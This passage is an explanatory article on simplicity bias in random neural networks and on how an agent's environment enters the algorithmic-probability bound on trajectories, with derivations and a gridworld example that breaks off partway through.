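# From network parameters to an agent's behavior: how the environment enters simplicity-bias predictions

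## Background: agents, random networks and the bound on complex outputs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a process with random inputs to produce simple results far more often than complex ones. Neural networks are one example. The function a network computes depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When researchers choose those numbers at random, the function is usually simple. A formula from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how much information an individual object contains, puts an upper limit on the probability of each result, and this limit is lower for more complex results.

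Most work on this limit concerns classifiers, networks that take an input and return a label. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. Whether a bias toward simple functions also means a bias toward simple behavior therefore depends on the agent's environment as well as its network.

### The loop of observation and action

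Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, describes an agent's behavior as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state, which produces the next observation. The policy is the function the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The environment is everything outside the policy that determines what happens next: the start state, the rule that turns a state and an action into the following state, the rule for what the agent observes, and any source of noise. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by running a policy in an environment for H steps. Many environments also give a numerical reward after each step. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, often with later rewards discounted, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

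A thermostat is about the smallest example of an agent. It observes the temperature of a room, and its action is to switch the heating on or off. Its policy might be "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise". The environment is the house, including its radiators and drafts, plus the weather and anyone who opens a window. If the thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes, a day's trajectory consists of 144 temperatures and 144 switch settings. If it earns one point for every reading within a degree of 20 and loses a little for fuel, the return is its total score for the day. Although the policy takes only six words to write down, the trajectory may be monotonous or quite irregular, and we can't tell which from the policy alone.

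In the agents considered here, a neural network computes the policy, so the network's parameters determine it. To ask whether random parameters favor simple policies, we need a measure of simplicity that applies to both functions and trajectories.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the coding theorem

The usual measure of a string's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole record. The conditional form, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. For the thermostat, K(settings|temperatures) is very small, even though the 144 switch settings might look messy on their own,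 because the threshold rule converts the temperatures into the settings.

The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. Theorems in the field include such constants in an O(1) term. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can be as large as the rest of the formula for short ones.

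A worse difficulty is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits and would print the string, so the string's complexity could not exceed a billion bits. Researchers therefore use an estimate, K̃, based on data compression. The common choice builds on a 1976 algorithm by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, which counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild a string. The estimate multiplies that count, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, by the logarithm of the string's length. Such a compressor detects repetition but misses subtler kinds of order.

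Complexity and probability meet in a result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s studied what a universal computer (one that can run any program) prints when its program is a run of coin flips. Leonid Levin later proved what is now called the coding theorem. If P(x) is the probability that such a machine prints x, then

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+O(1)).

The left-hand inequality follows directly, because the shortest program for x has K(x) bits and coin flips produce any particular sequence of K(x) bits with probability 2^(−K(x)). (No program the machine accepts may be the beginning of another, or the probabilities could sum to more than 1.) The right-hand inequality is more surprising, because it rules out a string that has no short program but is common because many long programs print it. Together, the inequalities tie probability to complexity almost exactly, so ten more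 bits of complexity make an output about a thousand times rarer.

### A weaker bound for ordinary maps

A neural network of fixed size and the folding of an RNA molecule are both maps that always produce an output from an input, so neither is a universal computer. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) showed that half of the coding theorem, the upper bound on an output's probability, still holds for such maps. The argument uses little more than counting.

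Let f be a map with 2^n equally likely inputs. Consider a program that is given f and n, which don't count toward its length. It applies f to every input and tallies the outputs, producing a complete list of outputs and their exact probabilities. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but K measures a program's length, not its running time. The program's length is O(1) because it consists only of a loop and a tally.

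Next the program assigns every output on the list a codeword by a standard recipe, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, which gives common outputs short codewords and rare outputs long ones. An output with probability P(x) gets a codeword of about 1 − log₂P(x) bits. If a quarter of all inputs lead to x, that is three bits; if one input in a million does, it is about twenty-one. Now anyone who holds f and n can specify x with the short program plus the codeword, so

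K(x|f,n) ≤ −log₂P(x) + O(1),

and after rearrangement

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+O(1)).

Up to this point the argument needs nothing from f except that it always gives an answer. The trouble is that K(x|f,n) depends on the map. An intricate output may be cheap to describe merely because f already contains most of it. To remove that dependence, note that one can always describe x from scratch by describing f and n and then x in terms of them, which means K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1). Put this into the bound and it becomes

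P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+K(f)+K(n)+O(1)).

This intermediate line follows directly from the inequalities that Dingle and colleagues give, though they do not print it. They go straight to the case where K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x), which they call a limited-complexity map. In that case K(x|f,n) is close to K(x), so the bound depends only on the output. The intermediate line is still useful because it shows that each extra bit in the description of f doubles the probability that the bound permits.

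The last move is a practical one. Replace the uncomputable K with the estimate K̃, and absorb the unknown constants into two numbers:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b).

This is the simplicity-bias bound. Dingle and colleagues present it as an ansatz, a form to test on real systems, rather than a theorem. The slope a is roughly log₂ of the number of outputs, divided by the largest K̃ among them. The default for b is zero, but a modest sample of outputs can give a more accurate value.

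The bound has five conditions. First, the map must have limited complexity, for the reason just given. A map built from a large random matrix violates this condition, and its strong bias is unrelated to complexity. Second, there must be many more inputs than outputs, because if each output had exactly one input, all outputs would be equally likely. Third, there must be many outputs, or small-size effects will obscure the pattern. Fourth, the map must be nonlinear, because linear maps favor no output over another. Fifth, the map must not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π. A short program can print those digits, so their K is low, but a compressor can't shorten them, so their K̃ is high. Such outputs could therefore appear far more often than the formula allows.

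Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several very different systems. One was the folding of 55-letter RNA sequences, where fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes account for half of all sequences. Another was a model of the daily biological clock, with nine coupled differential equations and fifteen adjustable parameters. Its output is a concentration that rises and falls over time, and they recorded each rise as a 1 and each fall as a 0. Most of the curves generated from random parameters had probabilities within one or two orders of magnitude of the predicted limit, which is close agreement for a formula that uses so little information about the equations.

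### Why simple outputs can be rare

The bound puts an upper limit on the probability of complex outputs. It still allows simple outputs to be rare, and in almost every map that researchers have examined, many of them are.

The lower bound in Levin's theorem exists because the shortest program for x is one of the possible inputs. An ordinary map accepts only its own kind of input, which need not include a short program for x. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) argue in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* that this makes the upper bound more fundamental. A simple map that often produced a complex output would be creating information from nothing, but no principle prevents it from producing some simple output only rarely.

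*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) compares two symmetric folds of a 15-letter RNA molecule with the same estimated complexity. One is about 560 times as probable as the other, because the rarer fold depends on isolated chemical bonds that seldom hold. Only a few specially ordered sequences produce it. The paper also shows more generally that an output can lie far below the limit only if all the inputs that produce it are unusually simple. Since simple inputs are scarce, all outputs that lie at least Δ bits below the limit have a combined probability of no more than about 2^(−Δ+1), up to the usual constant. For ten bits, that is one in 512.

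The bound is therefore a good guide to the outputs that random inputs produce, but a poorer guide to outputs picked from a list. Alaskandarani and Dingle measured the difference by guessing that the simpler output in each pair was the more probable one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a finite state transducer, one of the simplest models of computation, their guess was right for 79% of pairs generated by random inputs and 63% of pairs drawn uniformly from the set of outputs.

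The bound does not imply that most sampled outputs are simple. Even when any given simple output is far more probable than any given complex one, complex outputs may be more probable as a group because there are so many more of them. This turned out to matter a great deal for neural networks.

### Random networks as maps

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the bound to classifiers. The puzzle they wanted to explain was an old one. Networks often have many more parameters than training examples, and could fit those examples with countless functions that are wrong everywhere else, yet they tend to find functions that also work on new data. Their proposal starts from the parameter-function map, which takes a setting of the parameters to the function that the network then computes.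 (For an agent that function is the policy, and a further map, through the environment, leads from the policy to a trajectory.)

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this map meets the five conditions. The map can be described in three steps: read the list of parameters, put them into the given architecture, and evaluate the network on every input. The length of this description grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, n. A Boolean function of n inputs answers yes or no to each of the 2^n combinations of n bits, so a typical one takes 2^n bits to describe. (The paper's appendix prints 2^(2^n), which is the number of such functions, not the length of one.) For large n the map is therefore far simpler than its typical output. There are also many functions and far more parameter settings than functions, and networks are nonlinear. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the condition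 about pseudorandom outputs the least understood. Their empirical support for it is that they never saw a function with both high probability and high estimated complexity.

Their main experiment used a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one Boolean output. A function of seven bits is a string of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The network has about 2,000 parameters, which at 32 bits each would make about 64,000 bits of input for 128 bits of output. They drew parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies followed a simple law with no adjustable constants, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. If all functions were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats. Under the law, the most common function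 takes up about 1% of all parameter settings, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can reveal only about the top ten orders, and the rest is extrapolation. Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel–Ziv complexity, as the bound requires.

The argument for limited complexity holds for large n, but n was seven in the Boolean experiment. A whole function takes just 128 bits, and a program that builds a network and evaluates it would hardly be much shorter, so it is doubtful that the map was "far simpler than its typical output" in this case. Dingle and colleagues had already conjectured that the bound works well outside the range where anyone can prove it, and the experiment is evidence for that conjecture more than an application of the proof.

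Trained networks also differ from networks with random parameters. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that training picks roughly evenly from the parameter settings that fit the training data. Functions that occupy more of parameter space would then turn up more often after training too. On the small network, they compared how often two training methods arrived at each function with the frequencies this assumption predicts, and found close agreement with some scatter. They did not use plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, because it failed to fit the data in this task. They called the results promising and the question open.

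### Where the claim stands

By late 2026 the evidence that random classifier networks favor simple functions is strong. Researchers still disagree about how much of a trained network's behavior this bias explains.

The early work showed only that networks had a simplicity bias and generalized well, but some other property could have been responsible for the generalization. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the strength of the bias. In networks with tanh activation functions, a wider spread in the random initial weights pushes the network into a regime that physicists call chaotic, where the bias toward simple functions is weaker. They used the seven-bit setting again, this time with ten-layer networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. The networks with the weaker bias did much worse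 on the unseen inputs when the function to be learned was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no bias, which picked uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training half, did no better than chance.

The weakened networks were still heavily biased, with their simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each one falls as 2^(−K), the growth and the decline cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues observed nearly this flat distribution in the strongly biased networks. If the probability falls a little more slowly, say as 2^(−0.8K), functions at complexity 120 become, as a group, about a million times as likely as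 functions at complexity 20. A small change in the slope of the exponent therefore has a large effect, and an upper bound with a fitted slope does not by itself establish whether probability falls fast enough to offset the growth in the number of functions.

The same manipulation again made networks generalize worse on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On MNIST, Mingard and colleagues confirmed that it also made complex functions more common at random initialization. These systems are too large for the full calculation, so the link there is inferred from their resemblance to the small case. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why large networks generalize at all. They think biases from the training process itself are a likely source of the recent progress of large language models.

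Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, measured how far training departs from random choice. They took image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1 and considered all the weight settings that fit the training images perfectly. Using a method from statistical physics, they estimated how many of these settings reach each level of accuracy on new images, which gives the accuracy of a typical perfect fit chosen at random. With 30 training digits from MNIST, the typical fit of their basic network scored 28.5% on new digits, and stochastic gradient descent scored 55.9%. With 600 digits, the scores were 75.0% and 81.7%, but the gap between the typical fit and gradient descent on the full training set was still 13.5 points. The pattern was similar on pictures of clothing, although the gap did not narrow each time the training set grew.

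These numbers partly support both sides. With ten classes, blind guessing scores 10%, so even the random fits captured real structure from three examples per class. But training improved accuracy a great deal when data was scarce, so the assumption that it samples evenly among the fits looks wrong there. Pakman and colleagues conclude that optimization dominates with little data and that the architecture's own bias matters more as data increases.

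Work on language models supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 models, an early family of language models, generated strings of ten bits. Models with random parameters already preferred low-complexity strings. Pretrained models preferred them more strongly, and the larger pretrained models had the strongest preference. Although training strengthened this bias in the outputs, it also moves the network itself away from what is typical at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of parameter space around a trained network in which behavior stays about the same, and find that it shrinks as a language model trains. They interpret the shrinking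 volume as growing information content, as one would expect when a network learns.

The strength of the bias also seems to vary with architecture. Paren (2026, *Sometimes less is more*) trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and plain layered networks to decide whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the input bits is odd. The rule gets more complex as the bit string gets longer. Transformers coped better with noisy labels but struggled to learn the complex rules even with ample data, while the plain networks kept improving as data grew. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and some extra regularization, so architecture may not fully explain the difference. Paren also notes that the field has no agreed definition of "simple". Some groups measure it by the number of linear pieces in a decision boundary, others by the number of parameters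 a function needs, and others by how slowly the function varies with its input. Paren expects these measures to be highly correlated in practice, but does not test that.

The claim about random parameters has weaker support for networks that can run any program. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied transformers that apply the same block repeatedly with a growing memory. Musat proved that the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute a function tracks the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity. The results on whether random weights therefore favor simple programs are negative but limited. If one draws the weights independently and lets the network grow without limit, either small-weight networks become vanishingly rare or nearly all networks never print anything. Musat leaves open whether the networks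 in the first case might still favor simple programs for some other reason.

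## How the environment enters the map and its constant

The experiments on random networks only considered the map from parameters to the function a network computes. To apply the bound to an agent's behavior, we have to extend that map through the environment to a trajectory. The general theorems we need are already in the literature, but nobody appears to have published their application to a policy acting in an environment. We derive the steps of that application here and mark each one where it occurs.

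### From parameters to policy to trajectory

Let θ be one setting of the network's parameters. The parameter-function map f turns θ into a policy, π = f(θ). Running that policy in an environment E, which practitioners call a rollout, then gives a trajectory. If nothing in the environment is random, a rollout starts from a fixed state s₀ and repeats three operations H times:

o_t = O(s_t), a_t = π(o_t), s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).

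O is the rule for what the agent observes, and T is the rule for what happens next. The result is the trajectory τ. The closed-loop map F_E combines the two steps, so F_E(θ) = τ. The loop is closed because the action a_t affects the state s_{t+1} and therefore the next observation.

Reinforcement-learning researchers have measured simplicity bias at the first step. *SimBa* (2024) scores an architecture without reference to any environment, by drawing random parameters, measuring the complexity c of the function each network computes, and averaging 1/c. The score uses untrained networks because the data an agent learns from keeps changing during training, which makes trained networks hard to compare.

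Goals, however, concern outcomes, and a policy alone does not determine outcomes. Suppose the thermostat with the policy "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise" controls an air conditioner instead of a heater. In a room at 19 degrees, the cooling comes on, the room gets colder, and the cooling never stops. An observer would conclude that the device aims for cold, whereas with a heater the same observer would conclude that it aims for 20 degrees. The policy is the same in both cases, so the difference in apparent goal can only come from the trajectory.

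In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) also works from the record of a run. Ruffini argues that if a controller makes the world's output more compressible than it would be with the controller switched off, the controller behaves as if compressibility were its objective. Ruffini calls this a representation of the behavior and does not claim that the controller computes compressibility.

The second step also merges policies. A policy with seven binary inputs and two possible actions is one of 2^128 functions, but a ten-step run in a deterministic environment contains only ten actions and so can have at most 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes. Policies that differ only in situations the agent never reaches give the same trajectory. The probability of a trajectory is therefore a sum,

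P(τ) = sum of P(π) over all policies π that produce τ in E,

and a trajectory can be common because one simple policy is common or because a great many rare policies lead to it. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, makes the related point that two agents can perform the same sequence of actions with policies of very different complexity.

The bound has been applied to trajectories before, though not to those of agents. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) studied the logistic map, x_{k+1} = μx_k(1 − x_k), a one-line equation that can produce chaos. The inputs were the starting value and μ, and the output was a binary string recording whether x was above or below one half at each step. When μ ranged from 0 to 4, simple strings were much more common than complex ones, and the upper limit on log₁₀P fell by 0.18 per unit of complexity.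 When μ ranged from 3.57 to 4, where chaos is common, the limit fell by only 0.04 per unit. At μ = 4, the strings were about equally likely. The same short equation produced all these results, so simple dynamics allow simplicity bias in trajectories but don't guarantee it.

### The environment's description in the constant

To apply the bound to F_E, we define the complexity of a function as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Hernández-Orallo defines the complexity of an environment in the same way, counting its state space, transition rule, observation rule, reward rule and any other agents in it. Here K(E) includes all of these except the reward rule, which does not affect what happens next. An empty grid has a tiny K(E). A grid of 900 cells, where a coin flip decided whether each cell got a wall, has a K(E) of about 900 bits. A chess player's environment includes the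 opponent, so if the opponent is a chess engine, K(E) includes the engine's program.

The next two inequalities are derived here. One can build a program for F_E from the shortest programs for f, E and H, plus a fixed piece of code that runs the loop. Therefore

K(F_E) ≤ K(f) + K(E) + K(H) + O(1).

The intermediate form of the bound for ordinary maps was P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+K(f)+K(n)+O(1)), where the map has 2^n equally likely inputs. With F_E in place of f and τ in place of x, it becomes

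P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ)+K(f)+K(E)+K(H)+K(n)+O(1)).

Most of the added terms are small, and only K(E) has no natural limit. A standard architecture has a short description. A horizon of 1,000 steps takes about ten bits plus a little overhead to describe, and K(n) is at most about 25 bits plus overhead even for a network with a million 32-bit parameters.

The closest published result is an inequality by Ruffini for a deterministic world W coupled to a regulator R. The complexity of the world's output is at most K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R) + O(1), where M(W:R) is the information the two programs share. A complex output therefore requires a complex world or a complex regulator. But the inequality only bounds the complexity of one output from one known pair, and does not give the probability of that output for a regulator with randomly drawn parameters in a fixed world.

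Matching the bound on P(τ) to the practical form, P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)−b), with a = 1 gives a b of about −(K(f) + K(E) + K(H) + K(n)). A more complex environment therefore makes b more negative and raises the bound. Dingle and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a and b depend on the map but not on the output. Their values of b were 3.2 for RNA folding, 1.0 for the biological clock, 2.4 for a model of plant growth and −4.4 for a model of financial trading. All four are within a few bits of zero, which is consistent with the maps having short rules.

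For an agent, changing the environment changes the map. Within one environment, b is the same for every trajectory, so it cancels in comparisons. If one trajectory has a complexity of 100 bits and another 110, the limit for the first is about a thousand times higher, whatever K(E) is. But b can differ between environments, so two 100-bit trajectories, one from an environment that takes 40 bits to describe and one from an environment that takes 60, have limits that differ by a factor of about a million. A scatter plot that pools trajectories from several environments under one line therefore mixes different constants.

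### Only shared information matters

Adding the whole of K(E) is safe but usually far too generous. It allows for the worst case, in which every bit of the environment's description helps to describe the trajectory. A better bound comes from repeating the original counting argument with one change, which is to give E to the program at the start. From here on, f, H and n are free inputs as well. (Ruffini treats the time horizon in the same way.) The same tally and codewords, now for trajectories, show that K(τ|E) ≤ −log₂P(τ) + O(1), or

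P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ|E)+O(1)).

K(E) no longer appears in this conditional bound, which is the published inequality P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+O(1)) with F_E as the map. Only the application to a rollout is new here.

To see what this implies for K(τ), define the shared information as I(E:τ) = K(τ) − K(τ|E), the bits of the trajectory's description that the environment supplies. Substituting gives

P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ)+I(E:τ)+O(1)).

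So the bound needs a correction of I(E:τ), which exceeds K(E) by at most a constant and may be far smaller. Shared information is symmetric, up to an error that grows with the logarithm of the complexities involved, so the environment supplies about as many bits of the trajectory as the trajectory reveals about the environment.

Suppose a robot works in a building with a hundred rooms, and the furniture in each takes 500 bits to describe, so K(E) is at least 50,000 bits. If the robot visits only two rooms, its path ordinarily contains at most about 1,000 bits of information about the furniture. The crude bound multiplies the limit by at least 2^50,000, while the sharper one multiplies it by at most about 2^1,000.

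The 98 unvisited rooms have no effect on the probability of this path. We derive the argument here by comparing the real building with a second one that has the same two rooms and nothing in the others. A parameter setting produces the path in the real building exactly when its policy picks the recorded action at every observation along the way. Those observations are the same in the second building, so P(τ) is the same too. We can therefore replace K(E) in the crude bound with the complexity of the simplest environment that matches E along the trajectory.

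Trajectories in the same environment can share different amounts of information with it. The path of a robot that stays in a bare corridor shares little with the building, while the path of one that steers around every chair shares a lot, so no single b is right for both. The environment can also flatten the slope of the bound. If it supplied half the bits of every trajectory, the bound would become P(τ) ≤ 2^(−K(τ)/2+O(1)), and a researcher who plotted log₂ P(τ) against K(τ) would find a slope of −1/2 instead of −1.

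Most random agents should produce trajectories close to the conditional limit. Dingle and colleagues showed in 2019 that outputs far below the limit have a low total probability, for the form of the limit that takes the map as given. With F_E as the map, this implies that a randomly drawn network usually produces a trajectory with a probability near 2^(−K(τ|E)). Such a trajectory lies about K(E) − I(E:τ) bits below the crude limit, or about 49,000 bits for the robot that visits two rooms.

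A second derivation of the conditional bound also shows that its constant is the same for every environment. *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) gives what it describes as the first written proof in English of the conditional coding theorem. By this theorem, if a program can approximate a family of probabilities P(x|y) from below, then P(x|y) ≤ 2^(K(P)−K(x|y)+O(1)) for all x and y, where K(P) is the complexity of the whole family. Let x be the trajectory and y the environment (this substitution is again ours). The family is then "draw random parameters, run the policy in whatever environment is supplied", and its description includes f, H and n but no particular E. The constant therefore doesn't depend on E, so comparisons across environments are legitimate once K(τ|E) replaces K(τ). The theorem also doesn't need equally likely inputs, so it covers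 the bell-curve distributions from which researchers usually draw initial weights.

### What remains is the complexity of the actions

In a deterministic environment, the conditional bound has a simpler reading. Let α be the sequence of actions in τ. Anyone who has τ can copy out α, and anyone who has E and α can run the environment and recover all the states. Each conversion takes a short fixed program, so

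K(τ|E) = K(α|E) + O(1).

The states add no information once the environment E is known, and the bound limits how often random parameters produce action sequences that are complex given E. This result is also derived here, though the argument is elementary.

An action sequence can be complex on its own but simple given the environment E. Hernández-Orallo describes an environment that presents a patternless stream of observations and rewards the agent for repeating each one. The best action sequence α is as patternless as the stream, so K(α) is high. But K(α|E) is only a few bits, because the rule "copy what you observe" and the environment together determine every action. For any policy π, running it in the environment regenerates its trajectory τ, so K(τ|E) ≤ K(π) + O(1). A simple policy therefore always gives a trajectory that is simple given E, however irregular it looks. A complex policy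 can also give a trajectory that is simple given E, because it may never reach the situations in which its complexity would affect its actions.

Hernández-Orallo also proved that the simplest action sequence earning the maximum reward over t steps has a complexity of at most K(E) + K(t) + O(1), where E now includes the reward rule. With E given, the bound falls to K(t) + O(1). The proof is a short program that tries every action sequence and keeps the best. In chess, for example, perfect play can be specified in a few extra bits given the rules and the opponent's program, although the search would take impractically long. Since K ignores running time, the conditional bound allows optimal behavior to be common among random networks. But it is only an upper limit, and random networks can't carry out that search, so optimal behavior may still be extremely rare in practice.

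### Estimating conditional complexity

Removing K(E) leaves a quantity that is harder to measure. An ordinary compressor applied to a trajectory estimates K(τ). *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), for example, reports that the action sequences of a simulated two-legged walker become more compressible as it learns. This finding concerns the actions alone, without the environment as an input.

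Using such a number in the conditional bound can give a badly wrong answer. With binary actions, a compressor would assign a complexity of about H bits to the copying agent described above, when the correct conditional complexity is only a few bits. The resulting upper bound of about 2^(−H) could be far below the true probability, because copying the input is a simple policy that random networks may produce often. Compressing the simulator's source code together with the trajectory would hardly help. Lempel–Ziv compression detects repeated strings, and the code for a maze doesn't contain the paths through it, so the compressor would have to run the code to make use of it.

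Biologists face a related problem and have a partial solution. Dingle, Novev and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, asked how likely a molecule with shape x is to take on shape y after one random mutation. They derived the limit P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−K(y|x,f)+O(1)), where f is the map from genes to shapes, and dropped f from the condition on the grounds that its rules are simple. To estimate K(y|x), they compressed x and y joined together and subtracted the cost of x alone:

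K̃(y|x) ≈ K̃(xy) − K̃(x).

Any pattern in y that already occurred in x then adds little to the complexity. For exact Kolmogorov complexity, the corresponding equation holds only up to a logarithmic term.

For an RNA molecule of 40 letters, the predicted limit almost matched the data without any fitting. When pairs of new shapes were generated by random mutation, guessing that the one with the lower conditional complexity was more probable was right 86% of the time. The unconditional complexity K̃(y) was a poor predictor. For a short protein segment, the same guess was right 79% of the time, but K̃(y) worked nearly as well, probably because the starting shape was so simple that it contained little information about the new ones.

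*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on five less direct maps. It checked whether probability tended to fall as conditional complexity rose, whether the upper edge of the data was roughly a straight line, and whether the theory predicted that line's slope. For the biological clock, probability fell as complexity rose in 99% of cases and the edge was nearly always straight, but the predicted slope was right in only about 14%. For a simplified model of protein folding, probability fell in only about half the cases. On most of these maps the method is fairly good at ranking outcomes, but it is often poor at predicting their probabilities, partly because the slope depends on how many shapes a mutation can reach, which researchers seldom know.

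One of the five maps, especially relevant to complex environments, multiplies a 15-bit input by a 15 × 15 matrix of random entries and converts the result into 15 bits of output. The map therefore contains far more information than any of its outputs. As in the 2018 work, complex outputs were no rarer than simple ones, but the probability of moving from one output to another still fell weakly with conditional complexity in 89% of cases. Dingle and colleagues suggest that the map is complex enough to hide the ordinary bias but still far from a random assignment of outputs to inputs. They also speculate that the map's complexity explains the shallow slopes they found, which would fit the effect of shared information derived above.

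These studies condition on a previous output, not on the map, so they don't estimate K(τ|E) directly. But they suggest an experiment on agents that nobody appears to have run. The experimenter would record a trajectory τ, change one weight in the network, record the new trajectory τ′, and use K̃(ττ′) − K̃(τ) as the complexity of the change. The old trajectory already contains much of what the agent encountered in the environment, so it is a partial substitute for E that a compressor can use. It stops working as a substitute when the altered agent goes somewhere new, because it contains nothing about the new place.

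*Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) proposes estimating the conditional complexity K(y|x) by running a large collection of small Turing machines, each with x on its input tape, and counting how many halt with y as their output. The more machines that produce y, the lower the estimate. Because the machines compute with x, the method can in principle detect relations that a search for repeated strings would miss. But an environment would be a very large x, every new x requires running the machines again, and a full table covering all pairs of x and y is infeasible.

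### Noise and random seeds

The derivations so far assume that a parameter setting always gives the same trajectory. Ruffini also assumes a deterministic world, and Dingle and colleagues exclude shapes that vary between runs, where they expect their theory to fail. But many environments are random. Researchers can handle the noise in several ways, each of which changes what the bound applies to.

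One option is to count the noise as part of the input. The map then takes both the parameters and the random numbers, and P(τ) is the probability that a random network with randomly drawn numbers produces τ. In their 2018 trading model, Dingle and colleagues used noise as the entire input, and the output still showed simplicity bias.

In *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, Hamzi and Dingle (2024) fixed μ at 1, a value at which the noiseless system sinks to zero from any starting point. When they added a random kick at every step, the system produced varied strings, and simple ones were the most common. Their system has no policy, so if a noisy agent produces mostly simple trajectories, the network may not be the cause. Counting noise as an input also breaks the link with action sequences, because the actions and the environment's rules alone no longer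 determine the states.

Noise in the recording affects the measured behavior but never enters the loop between agent and environment. When Hamzi and Dingle added increasing amounts of noise to their measurements, the slope of the upper limit flattened from −0.12 to −0.10 and then to −0.04. They suggest that noise of some kind explains the shallow slopes in several earlier studies. A faulty sensor in the agent has further effects because it changes what the agent does next.

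A researcher can also draw the random numbers once and reuse them for every policy. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, showed that this is always possible in principle. Moving all the random numbers into the start state turns any environment in the standard formalism of reinforcement learning into an equivalent one with deterministic transitions. Every result for deterministic environments then holds, but the numbers become part of E and the bound applies only to that draw.

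Truly random numbers in the environment can make K(E) enormous. A single 32-bit number per step for 1,000 steps adds about 32,000 bits, although a trajectory shares only the bits that affect it. Most simulators instead compute their "random" numbers from a short seed, which adds only the seed and the generator's code to K(E). A compressor can't detect that the numbers came from a short seed, so trajectories affected by them have the pseudorandomness problem from the original list of conditions, in this case caused by the environment.

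Finally, one can average over the noise. Averaging each trajectory's probability over all possible noise gives the same probability as counting the noise as an input. Ng and Jordan instead run each policy on the same fixed set of random draws and average the return. The map then goes from parameters to a single number, and the bound limits how often random networks achieve a particular average return. Very different behaviors can earn the same average return, so this bound gives little information about what the agent does.

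## A worked example: random policies on a sixteen-cell grid

The crude bound and the conditional bound are easiest to compare in a case small enough to work out exactly. We built the following example for this reference.

An agent lives on a 4 × 4 grid and starts in the top left corner. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. (A 5 × 5 example in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, reproduced on the web page *Gridworld*, uses the same wall rule.) The agent observes only which cell it is in. It has no memory and no clock, so its policy is a table with one action for each cell. With four options for each of the sixteen cells, there are 4^16 = 2^32 policies, or about 4.3 billion. We draw one uniformly at random and run it for 100 steps, although any horizon of at least 16 would give the same results.

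The parameters are the table itself, stored as 32 bits, and every setting gives a different policy. The policies therefore have no simplicity bias. Most of them are also complex. Fewer than 2^22 programs are shorter than 22 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a complexity below 22 bits.

### Counting the policies behind each trajectory

Suppose the table's entry for the corner is "up". The agent bumps into the wall, stays put and looks up the same entry again, so it hits the wall a hundred times in all. The same happens with "left", so half of all policies never leave the corner.

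The other half move right or down, into a cell beside one wall. From there, one of the four moves hits the wall and another leads back to the corner, where the policy repeats its first move. Either way, the agent never reaches a third cell, so half of the policies that leave the corner, or a quarter of the total, visit exactly two cells. Adding the half that never leave the corner, three quarters of all policies visit at most two cells.

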